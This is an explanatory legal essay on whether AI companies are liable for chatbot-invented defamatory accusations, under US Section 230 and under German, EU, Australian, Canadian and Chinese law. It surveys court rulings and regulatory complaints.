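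Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden introduced Section 230 in 1995, according to the digital rights group EFF (2019). Earlier that year, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Cox and Wyden wanted to let services remove objectionable posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

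Section 230's protection is very strong where it applies. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), anonymous messages falsely presented Kenneth Zeran as a seller of T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained to the company, but a federal appeals court held that it was immune even after it had been told about the messages. If Section 230 covered chatbot answers, the complaints that Starbuck and Keene say they sent to Google could not make Google liable.

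### The text and the three-part test

Subsection (c)(1), the central provision of U.S. Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), forbids treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" available online.

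Courts apply this text as a three-part test. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from somebody else.

Henderson and colleagues think an AI company that offers its chatbot online almost certainly passes the first part, although the maker of a model that runs offline on a user's own device might not. The statute also covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". That phrase is part of the definition of who may invoke Section 230, so it doesn't settle who created an AI summary, even though "digest" seems to fit one.

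A defamation claim meets the second part because publication is one of its elements, but some product claims don't. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), for example, Georgia's highest court allowed a claim that Snapchat had designed a speed filter in a way that encouraged dangerous driving. A falsely accused person could likewise challenge the chatbot's design, but a court might still treat the suit as a publisher claim because the harm comes from the words.

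Most of the disagreement is about the third part. A company can merely host some of the information on a page and create other information on the same page, so a court has to determine who created the particular statement that caused the harm.

### Material contribution

The leading case on that question is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for housemates to state characteristics such as their sex and sexual orientation, and used the answers to build profiles. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230 did not protect the site from claims that the profiles broke housing discrimination law. Section 230 did protect the site's open-ended "Additional Comments" box, because its generic prompt neither required nor encouraged anything illegal (Villanueva, 2026, *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This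 True?'*).

Under this distinction, known as the material contribution test, a company helps to develop content, and so loses immunity for it, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The *Roommates* court gave an example from libel. If someone writes that a named person did not steal an artwork and the website deletes the word "not", the website is responsible for the resulting false accusation.

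Search engines have done well under this test. Colin O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion after he searched for his own name on Google and found an entry that seemed to connect him with "indecency with a child". He had never been involved in such a case. The Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarizes judicial opinions, had listed an earlier lawsuit of his directly after a child-indecency case, and Google's preview showed the description of that case and the name of his, separated by an ellipsis.

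O'Kroley lost. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, Judge Sutton (2016) wrote for the appeals court that Google had done only ordinary editing of someone else's text when it removed spaces, changed the font and kept the result up after O'Kroley complained. O'Kroley argued that the ellipsis made Google responsible for linking him to the crime. Sutton replied that the ellipsis was already in the Texas Advance Sheet's own preview, so Google had not added it. That reply leaves open what would have happened if Google's software had joined the two cases itself.

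In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith argued that Yelp had created new content by turning reviews into a star rating. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the rating was based on what users had submitted. The ruling helps AI companies somewhat, since it means a service can change the form of other people's information without becoming its creator.

### One accusation in four forms

Suppose an AI search tool tells a user that Brian Lee, an imaginary plumber in Dayton, Ohio, robbed a jewelry shop. The accusation is false, but it could have reached the screen in several ways:

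- A forum post falsely says that Lee robbed the shop, and the tool quotes the post word for word.
- The tool restates the same false post in new words without changing its meaning.
- One web page accurately describes Lee's plumbing business and another accurately reports that a different Brian Lee robbed the shop. The tool merges them and falsely identifies the plumber as the robber.
- No page connects anyone called Brian Lee with a robbery, and the tool invents the false accusation.

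Section 230 very probably protects the company when the tool quotes the post, because the forum user wrote the accusation and the tool shows someone else's text, as Google did in *O'Kroley*. Henderson and colleagues expect a system that can only quote existing text to have a better chance of immunity than one that writes its own.

Even a word-for-word quotation can create a falsehood, though. If the post says "Police no longer think Lee robbed the shop" and the tool displays only "Lee robbed the shop", the cut creates the accusation even though every word comes from the forum. This resembles the deleted "not" in *Roommates*. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and quoted a medical website's list of things *not* to do.

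The hardest case to decide is an accurate paraphrase of a forum user's false statement. The company can argue that the user supplied everything false and damaging, and that the new wording adds nothing to the harm. The accused person can answer that the sentence is the company's own and that the statute covers anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information. Some courts are receptive to that answer. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports a ruling that treated the data company LiveRamp as a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for the dossiers on people in its marketplace.

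The company has the better argument under the material contribution test, because the test concerns what makes a statement unlawful, and the post already contained that. But the argument works only if the paraphrase is faithful. If the post says that a neighbor heard a rumor about Lee and the tool states the robbery as fact, the tool has added the certainty that makes the sentence so damaging. A judge would have to compare the two texts closely, which makes an early dismissal less likely.

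A chatbot can also endorse an accusation. Suppose someone falsely posts on X that Lee robbed the shop, and another user asks Grok whether it is true. If Grok says yes, X still has a strong immunity defense for hosting the post, but Villanueva considers the answer separate information that the platform may itself have generated. The answer also looks like an independent check of the accusation.

Section 230 immunity plausibly does not cover the merged version. Both source pages are accurate, and neither contains an accusation against the plumber. Only the tool made the false claim that the two men are the same person. An ordinary search engine might show the two pages next to each other, but it would leave the reader to decide whether they are about the same man.

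The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (2022) supports this conclusion. People sued a background-check company that sold reports compiled from public records, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar two of their claims at that stage. Mondaq's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* explains that the company's own summaries and omissions had plausibly made its reports of criminal history misleading. The claims arose under a credit reporting statute, but the reasoning applies naturally to an AI summary that misstates who committed a crime.

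In Bing's false account of Jeffery Battle, the word "however" had the same effect as the ellipsis in *O'Kroley*. Sutton could trace the ellipsis to the Texas Advance Sheet, but if Microsoft's software added the "however", Microsoft could not attribute it to another source in the same way.

The company's Section 230 defense is weakest when the model invents the accusation, because nobody else on the web provided it. An AI company might argue that its chatbot only "remixes" its training data. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot*, that argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it.

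The user is the only other person who could have provided an invented accusation. If a user pastes in a paragraph that falsely accuses Lee and asks for a shorter version, the user has supplied the accusation, and the company has a reasonable claim to immunity. If the user only asks who Lee is, the user has supplied Lee's name but not the accusation.

Proving where a falsehood came from may be difficult. A search tool can keep a record of the pages it retrieved, but a chatbot that answers from training alone has no such record, even though models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. Courts generally treat Section 230 as an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to establish, so a company that can't identify the original author may be unable to use it.

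If the developer counts as the creator of a false answer, Section 230 may protect others who spread it. The law covers users as well as services, so someone who reposts a false Grok answer can argue that another party provided it. A shop that installs another company's chatbot on its website could argue the same, though less convincingly if the shop's own instructions or documents helped cause the error.

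### The case against immunity

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the issue in February 2023 during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. He said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content. And that is not protected." He immediately added that the Court should assume this was right and asked what would follow for YouTube, though commentators often quote the remark as his settled view. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

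Cox and Wyden both said in March 2023 that the law would not protect AI chatbots. Cox told The Washington Post that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. The two legislators' statements don't bind a court, and neither was thinking about chatbots when the law passed in 1996. But their reading follows the definition they wrote. *Section 230*, an overview for Congress by Brannon and Holmes (2024), likewise notes that the statute does not shield companies from responsibility for information they have developed.

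Henderson and colleagues reach a more qualified conclusion. They think a basic language model is unlikely to receive immunity in many cases, because it writes new text. They expect the analysis to be harder when a model retrieves documents and paraphrases them, and they warn that a citation can make matters worse by giving a source's authority to a claim the source doesn't contain.

The way a company trains its model may also matter. Many companies pay contractors to write sample answers, which makes the model's output look more like the company's own speech. Ratings that users give without direction from the company make it look less like the company's speech. Henderson and colleagues point out that relying entirely on material from outsiders could strengthen a company's immunity but also make its model easier for outsiders to manipulate.

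### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, a lawyer who writes about internet law, made an early case for protecting ChatGPT. According to Henderson and colleagues, she argued that a court could extend immunity to output because it derives from third-party content. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* reports another argument, that the developer supplies a general tool and did not create the specific answer. The user chose the question, other people wrote the training text, and no employee decided to say anything about Brian Lee.

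These arguments are strongest when the output stays close to its source. They are weak when the accusation is invented, because all writers draw their language from what they have read, and a reporter who makes up a robbery can't blame the people who wrote earlier crime stories. The absence of a human decision is relevant to fault, but it matters less under Section 230 because the definition of a content provider doesn't mention intent or knowledge.

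Another argument against liability is that it would suppress useful answers. A company that could be sued over any mistake might stop answering questions about lawsuits, criminal records or disciplinary findings, even when the public record is clear. Small companies, unlike large ones, might not be able to afford the legal fees. The court in *Zeran* worried about a similar effect on services that receive complaints.

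That worry is reasonable, but *Zeran* concerned a company that could not control what its users wrote. An AI company can change how its system writes, for example by requiring a source that names the right person before the system accuses anyone. Complete immunity would remove much of the legal incentive to do so. Even without Section 230, the fault rules would still protect a careful company that makes an honest mistake.

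### What courts have decided

As of August 2026, no court had clearly decided whether Section 230 covers a false accusation that a chatbot wrote. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review of the case law dated August 3, called the treatment of generative AI output an "issue of first impression", one that courts had yet to resolve. The closest rulings concern advertisements.

In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to write new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta invoked Section 230 and argued that the tool was neutral.

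Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California rejected that defense on March 24, 2026. He relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist who asked the tool for an ad about earning 10% a week. The tool added a line about people tired of "living paycheck to paycheck" and a promise of steady income from a proven system. Seeborg acknowledged that scammers had inspired such wording but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

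On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a similar suit whose plaintiffs objected to the algorithm that spread the ads, not to AI that wrote them. Section 230 protected Meta there because the scammers alone had created the content. The two rulings suggest that a search engine company is immune for ranking a defamatory page first but may not be immune for writing its own defamatory summary above it.

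Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says *Bouck* could be read to exclude newly generated material from Section 230 while still protecting verbatim copying. This reading would deny protection even to an accurate paraphrase. It probably goes further than Seeborg needed to, since he asked whether Meta had written some of the false statements that made the ads fraudulent, and an AI tool that faithfully restates a forum post has not done that.

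*Bouck* is also limited as an authority because it is one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, in a case that was not about defamation. The investors also lost in the end. In June 2026 Seeborg held that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy stock, a federal securities statute barred the investors' state-law claims. Goldman describes this as a familiar pattern in which plaintiffs get past Section 230 and then fail on the claim itself. A defamation plaintiff could likewise show that the company's software wrote the accusation but fail to prove fault.

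Other rulings show that the law is unsettled. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a businessman sued over ads in which scammers impersonated him, and another judge on the same court let the suit continue because Meta's tools might have shaped the ads. But in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a website keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further than most in limiting immunity, holding that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child.

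Courts may first answer this question in a case about images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reports that three teenagers from Tennessee have sued xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material.

Section 230 has also become less useful to defendants in California. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply the section (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). An AI company that loses its Section 230 argument at the start may therefore have to go through discovery, and possibly a trial, before an appeals court considers that argument.

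### Why defendants have held back

Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit concerned damages, publication and actual malice, not Section 230. According to Brown and Hummel's summary, OpenAI argued that the *Walters* case should be dismissed because the journalist knew the output was false and the terms of use warned about errors.

A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) noticed the same omission in the litigation against Character.AI and inferred that companies doubt the defense would work for chatbots. That is plausible, but companies may also have tactical reasons for leaving it out. A defendant with a good argument about fault or damages has little reason to ask for the first ruling on Section 230, because a loss would help every later plaintiff. Leaving the defense out of an early motion doesn't necessarily give it up, since a defendant can usually raise it in its formal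 answer to the complaint.

These cases would also be poor ones for a defendant to test the immunity argument, because Walters and Starbuck both complained of invented accusations, for which that argument is weakest. Google would have a better chance in a case where an AI Overview had accurately summarized someone else's false article.

AI companies may also want to keep their First Amendment arguments. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026) describes a trade-off between presenting output as the company's own expression and presenting it as information from others. The positions don't always conflict. For example, a newspaper uses its own judgment in choosing which readers' letters to print. But a company would find it much harder to take both positions about a single sentence that no one else wrote. The same alert warns that features which generate new content might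 lose both protections.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from Section 230's protection. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The sponsors said the bill would clarify existing law, but Henderson and colleagues observe that introducing it suggests the law might otherwise protect AI. Courts usually give little weight to a bill that never passed, so its failure doesn't help either side much.

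Other legislators want to repeal Section 230 entirely. In December 2025, a bipartisan group including Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would do so two years after the bill's enactment. The section was still in force in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit decided *California v. Meta*.

Repealing Section 230 would expose forums and social networks to suits over what their users write, and would expose AI search companies to suits over false accusations they had accurately quoted from someone else. Repeal might change very little for a person whom a chatbot accused of an invented crime, because Section 230 probably doesn't protect the company in that case and the plaintiff would still have to prove fault.

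## How do courts and regulators outside the United States treat the same falsehoods?

Few countries give online services an immunity as broad as Section 230. European Union law protects web hosts and search engines more narrowly, and German courts have already decided whether that protection covers AI summaries. The most detailed ruling came from a regional court in Munich on May 28, 2026 (case 26 O 869/26). LG München I (2026) is the official German text, and Munich Regional Court I (2026) is an English translation.

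### The publishers and the false scam warnings

The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On January 20, 2026, a search for the name of the publishing house's online shop and *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested adding, produced an AI Overview. The summary began with "Yes" and falsely stated that the business was known for dubious practices. A second search six days later produced another false version. Together, the summaries falsely accused the publishers of trapping customers in subscriptions, demanding money from people who had already paid, and changing names to avoid being identified.

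The errors arose because both AI Overviews conflated the publishers with a different business. They relied on an article in which a law firm warned about that business and never mentioned the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies that the AI Overviews named as their associates.

The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointing to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

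### Why the court attributed the summaries to Google

German courts can order a *Störer*, a person who interferes with someone else's rights, to stop, and the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. A direct *Störer* causes the interference, while an indirect one knowingly contributes to it. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, treated search engines as indirect *Störer* that have to act only after someone alerts them to a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews because they only display other people's information.

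The Munich court disagreed and attributed the statements to Google as a direct *Störer*, because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also relied on the content of the summaries, which answered the question in new wording, sorted the material under headings that no source used, and included advice for readers. Most importantly, they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages.

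The Munich judges also found that the reasons for limiting search engines' liability did not apply to AI Overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that search engines could not investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich judges thought that people could find their way around the internet with links alone, and that Google could check an AI Overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it was based on.

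The court used the same reasoning to reject Google's claim to immunity under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 6 protects a host, meaning a company that stores information supplied by its users, as long as the company doesn't know the information is illegal or acts quickly once it does. The court held that Google was not acting merely as a host. Even a host would have had only limited protection, because Article 6 still allows courts to order a service to end a violation.

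The court also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never accused them of anything. It reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would have nobody to sue.

### The reader who could have checked

Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that users might be able to discover the error, but held that this does not normally excuse the person who made the statement. German press law already protects people from false headlines that readers may see without opening the newspaper. The judges applied the same rule to AI Overviews, which readers can understand without clicking anything. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

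*Walters* came out differently partly because the Georgia court considered a reader as well informed as Riehl, while the Munich court considered a casual reader. The Munich court's approach seems closer to how people use a search page. Its reasoning also depended on the display, because it found no indication in the text that it might be unreliable, and Google had put further explanations behind a three-dot menu. A prominent warning beside a particular accusation might therefore have some effect in a later German case, though a general notice probably would not.

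The court left open whether Google is liable from the moment a false summary first appears. It said one might consider requiring Google to check a statement only after a complaint, but it did not need to settle this because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected Google's attempt to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by an intellectual property law firm, suggests that this duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the summary is.

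### What the publishers won

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If Google doesn't pay, its managers can in principle go to jail. The order is not limited to Germany. The publishers had not asked for damages, and the court awarded none.

Google pointed out that the summaries had since changed and now included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The court granted the injunction anyway, because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the false accusations again. Under German law, a defendant usually removes that risk by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and Google had not signed one.

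Google had to prove that the factual accusations that damaged the publishers' reputation were true. It submitted critical customer reviews, but the court held that posts by unknown reviewers were not proof that their claims were accurate. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to prove that a statement is false, at least when it involves a matter of public concern.

The court classified the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which normally receives strong protection in Germany. It prohibited this statement too, because the opinion rested mainly on the false link to other companies. The judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. This conflicts with Volokh's view of the First Amendment, under which AI output would receive the same protection as a newspaper.

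The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved a claim that they worked with a debt collection company, and the court did not consider that claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. Neither summary contained the other statement they objected to; at most, readers might have inferred it.

This was an interim ruling, which German courts make on affidavits and documents without a full trial. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal, and the appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its decision will end the interim case, because German procedure doesn't allow such cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice. That court could consider the issue only if one of the parties starts full proceedings or a different case raises it.

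### Do individuals get the same protection?

Because the Munich claimants were companies, the court relied on a company's right to its business reputation and did not apply EU data protection law, which covers only individuals. But its reasons for attributing the summaries to Google did not depend on who the claimants were. If anything, an individual should have a stronger case, since the German constitution bases individuals' personality rights partly on human dignity.

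The regional court in Aachen applied the reasoning to an individual on September 24, 2026, in case 8 O 268/26. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and department head at a university hospital until that summer. On August 28 a colleague told him about the results of a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with longer texts, falsely stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. It also falsely described a dismissal and a six-figure settlement, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*. The AI had apparently attributed the history of another former senior employee of the hospital to him. The newspaper articles it linked to did not name him.

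The doctor complained to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed. The court then prohibited three versions of the text. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the court accepted the doctor's sworn statement that the accusations were false, and the judges also knew that the criminal case had involved someone else.

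The Aachen judges wrote that Google could easily have checked the complaint by presenting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This is poor advice, because Copilot repeated its false accusation when Bernklau questioned it, and a chatbot can also accept a false denial from someone who really was convicted. It would have been safer to read the linked articles, which did not name the doctor.

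The Aachen order does not show what happens when nobody has complained, because Google already knew about the problem, as it did in Munich. The Munich court had noted that EU data protection law generally takes precedence over national law where it applies, which might have required individuals to use a different legal route. But the Aachen court based its order on the German Civil Code, according to *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, an account by the law firm Löffel Abrar.

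### Hamburg, Berlin and the unsettled German law

The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result before either of these rulings. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had falsely claimed in a post on X that Campact, a German campaign organization, received taxpayers' money. Campact objected, and on September 23, 2025, the court issued an interim injunction against xAI (case 324 O 461/25), treating the post on Grok's account as the company's own statement. Political opponents could use the falsehood to question Campact's independence, although it did not accuse Campact of a crime. Publication was easy to prove because the post was public.

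Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging. He also cites two competition-law rulings, from Frankfurt in September 2025 and Hamm in May 2026. The Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect AI Overview but rejected the surgeons' claim because the summary of a medical procedure was "ultimately not false", as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reported. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give the first national guidance on AI output.

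By contrast, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI answers about cheaper imitations of perfumes on June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court noted that Google's AI writes a new text for every search, so nobody can reliably reproduce an answer. According to Grünecker, the court held that users understand the answers as summaries of other websites and not as Google's own commercial communication.

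For people in the Aachen doctor's position, the Munich reasoning is more convincing than the Berlin reasoning. The Berlin court was deciding whether Google had advertised with somebody's trademark, not who is responsible for a false accusation. A summary that draws on other websites can still contain an accusation that none of them made. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and fears that the Munich approach will encourage companies to remove too much.

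### The data protection route

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law and also applies in Norway. It covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, including false information. Article 5 requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A company normally has one month to respond to such a request.

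This route avoids several problems in a defamation case, because the accused person doesn't have to show that anyone else read the statement, that it damaged their reputation or that the company was at fault. In Germany, Bernklau's criminal complaint failed, but he got a brief correction after a data protection official contacted Microsoft.

The best-known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. Anyone who knew him could have recognized him from these details and might have taken them as a sign that the rest was true.

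The Vienna-based privacy organization noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust its model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and that a notice about possible mistakes did not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

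In May 2024 a task force of Europe's national data protection authorities reported that users were likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate. It concluded that warning users about unreliable output was useful but not enough to comply with the accuracy principle in EU data protection law. The report did not bind any court.

It is less clear what OpenAI would have to correct. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because it contains numerical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, Holmen has rights over the answers ChatGPT gives but not over the model itself. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, advised that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data contains any. That decision affects whether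 a company can simply block a false statement or has to change the model, which may be technically difficult.

No authority appears to have announced a decision on Holmen's complaint. Jurisdiction is part of the difficulty, since the GDPR usually gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office, which for OpenAI is Ireland. Noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping Norway would handle it. An earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong, went from Austria to Ireland in September 2024, and the Irish authority was still working on it in March 2025.

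People can also sue for compensation under the GDPR, including for distress. The EU's Court of Justice has held that they must prove actual damage as well as an infringement, though the damage need not be serious. In December 2025, in *Russmedia*, the same court ruled on a false advertisement that offered a woman's sexual services without her knowledge. It held that the website could not use the EU's immunity for hosts to avoid its data protection duties. An AI company would have even less reason to expect that immunity to help, because its own system writes the falsehood.

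The GDPR protects freedom of expression and information, so a person with a real conviction can't always have information about it erased. In a 2022 case about search results, the Court of Justice required people who say information is inaccurate to supply the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, but they did not first need to win a court case against the website. That is a sensible model for complaints about AI output, since it screens out bare denials without requiring a lawsuit.

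### Hood in Australia and MacIsaac in Canada

In March 2023, lawyers for the Australian mayor Brian Hood sent OpenAI a concerns notice because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery. Australian law requires this formal complaint before a defamation suit and gives the publisher 28 days to offer a correction or other amends. Hood had dropped his plan to sue by early 2024, when newer versions of ChatGPT no longer made the false claim. The dispute set no precedent, but it suggests that a mandatory complaint can help both sides when the accused person mainly wants a correction.

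If Hood had sued, he would have needed to show that the falsehood caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. He would not have had to prove actual malice, although he was an elected official. OpenAI might have cited *Google v. Defteros* (2022), in which Australia's highest court held that Google did not publish a newspaper article merely by linking to it. But ChatGPT had written the accusation against Hood and had not linked to anything.

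In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia canceled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, after Google's AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The AI had apparently confused him with another man who shared his last name. The First Nation apologized to him once it learned of the mistake.

MacIsaac has better evidence than most people in his position because the organizers read the accusation and acted on it, which helps to prove both publication and harm. A US court would probably treat a famous musician as a public figure and require him to prove actual malice, a rule that Canada's Supreme Court declined to adopt in 1995. Under *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), once a plaintiff proves that the defendant published damaging words about them, the law presumes that the words are false and harmful, and the plaintiff does not have to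 prove carelessness.

The defendant can still prove the truth or use another defense. *Grant* created a defense for publishers who report responsibly on matters of public interest, and England and Australia have comparable ones. An AI company would find these public-interest defenses awkward to use because they depend on what a publisher did to verify a story or what it reasonably believed, and no one at Google verified the story about MacIsaac or believed anything about it.

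English law is broadly similar to Australia's. It requires serious harm and has no actual malice rule. No English court appears to have decided a libel claim over an accusation that a chatbot invented. In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the news site BNN Breaking in January 2024. Microsoft's MSN portal had shown Fanning's photograph with a BNN story about an unnamed Irish broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct, falsely suggesting he was the defendant. The case does not appear to have produced a judgment on liability.

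### China and India

A Chinese court has considered how much care an AI company owes its users, in a case that did not concern reputation. A man asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026. It held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise for the company. It also held that the chatbot's answers were a service, not a product, so the man had to prove fault. The company's warnings and its efforts to improve accuracy counted in its favor.

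China's Civil Code expressly protects reputation, so a person whom a Chinese chatbot falsely called a criminal would have a stronger interest at stake. But the Hangzhou ruling suggests that the company behind the chatbot may argue that it took reasonable precautions, much as OpenAI successfully did in Georgia.

No Indian court appears to have decided whether an AI company is liable for an accusation its system invented. In its pending suit against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, the news agency ANI complains that ChatGPT has attributed invented stories to it. The suit is mainly about copyright, so it may end without a ruling on reputational harm.

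### Why the new EU product law won't help much

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive does not cover reputational harm, despite its apparent similarity to the theory Nina Brown proposes for the United States. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, purely economic losses and privacy violations do not trigger liability on their own.

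The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not cover Wolf River Electric's canceled contracts, and it excludes companies as claimants anyway. A person diagnosed with depression after a false accusation might have an argument. The manufacturer would reply that the harm came from information, which the directive says is not a product. In an earlier case, the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An AI system differs because the software itself is now a product, so a court would have to decide whether a false sentence is a defect in the software or just harmful content.

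The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act gives people only the right to complain to a regulator and leaves their other legal remedies unchanged. National defamation law and the GDPR therefore remain the main options in Europe.

### How the United States differs

The largest difference is whether the claimant must prove fault. The doctor in Aachen did not have to prove that anybody at Google was careless, while even a private American plaintiff must prove at least negligence. But the German rule applies to orders to stop. To get money, a German claimant normally has to prove fault, and compensation for the injury to personality itself is available only in serious cases. Canadian courts can award damages without proof of carelessness.

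American law mainly offers money, which is what a business with canceled contracts needs. Someone with no provable losses may care more about stopping the accusation. American judges are reluctant to order a defendant to stop making a statement before a final ruling that it is false, because the First Amendment strongly disfavors restraining speech in advance. The order Starbuck wants would apply only after such a ruling.

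German courts are also much faster than American ones. The doctor obtained his order 27 days after he learned of the accusation, and the Munich publishers won theirs less than four months after their first letter to Google. *Walters* lasted about two years, and Starbuck waited nine months just to defeat Google's motion to dismiss.

A court that acts within days is less likely to notice when a claimant is lying. The Aachen court issued its order without first hearing from Google, according to Löffel Abrar, and relied mainly on the doctor's sworn statement. A guilty person could lie in such a statement. German law discourages this by punishing false affidavits and by making claimants pay for losses caused by an injunction that should never have been granted. The risk is also smaller when the judge can compare the AI's answer with its sources, as the courts could in both Google cases.

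A foreign ruling may be of little use against an American company with no property abroad. Under the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal law, American courts refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. A Canadian award made without proof of fault would usually fail that test. A claimant in Europe or Canada can collect from Google without an American court's help, because Google has offices and income there, but might collect nothing after winning a case over a small American startup's chatbot.

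## How can a model be made less likely to invent or misplace an accusation?

Court orders and damages usually come after someone has read the accusation. Developers can act earlier by changing how they train a model, what it retrieves before answering, and which answers a filter blocks. These measures tend to work better for famous people than for private individuals.

### Why private people are the hard case

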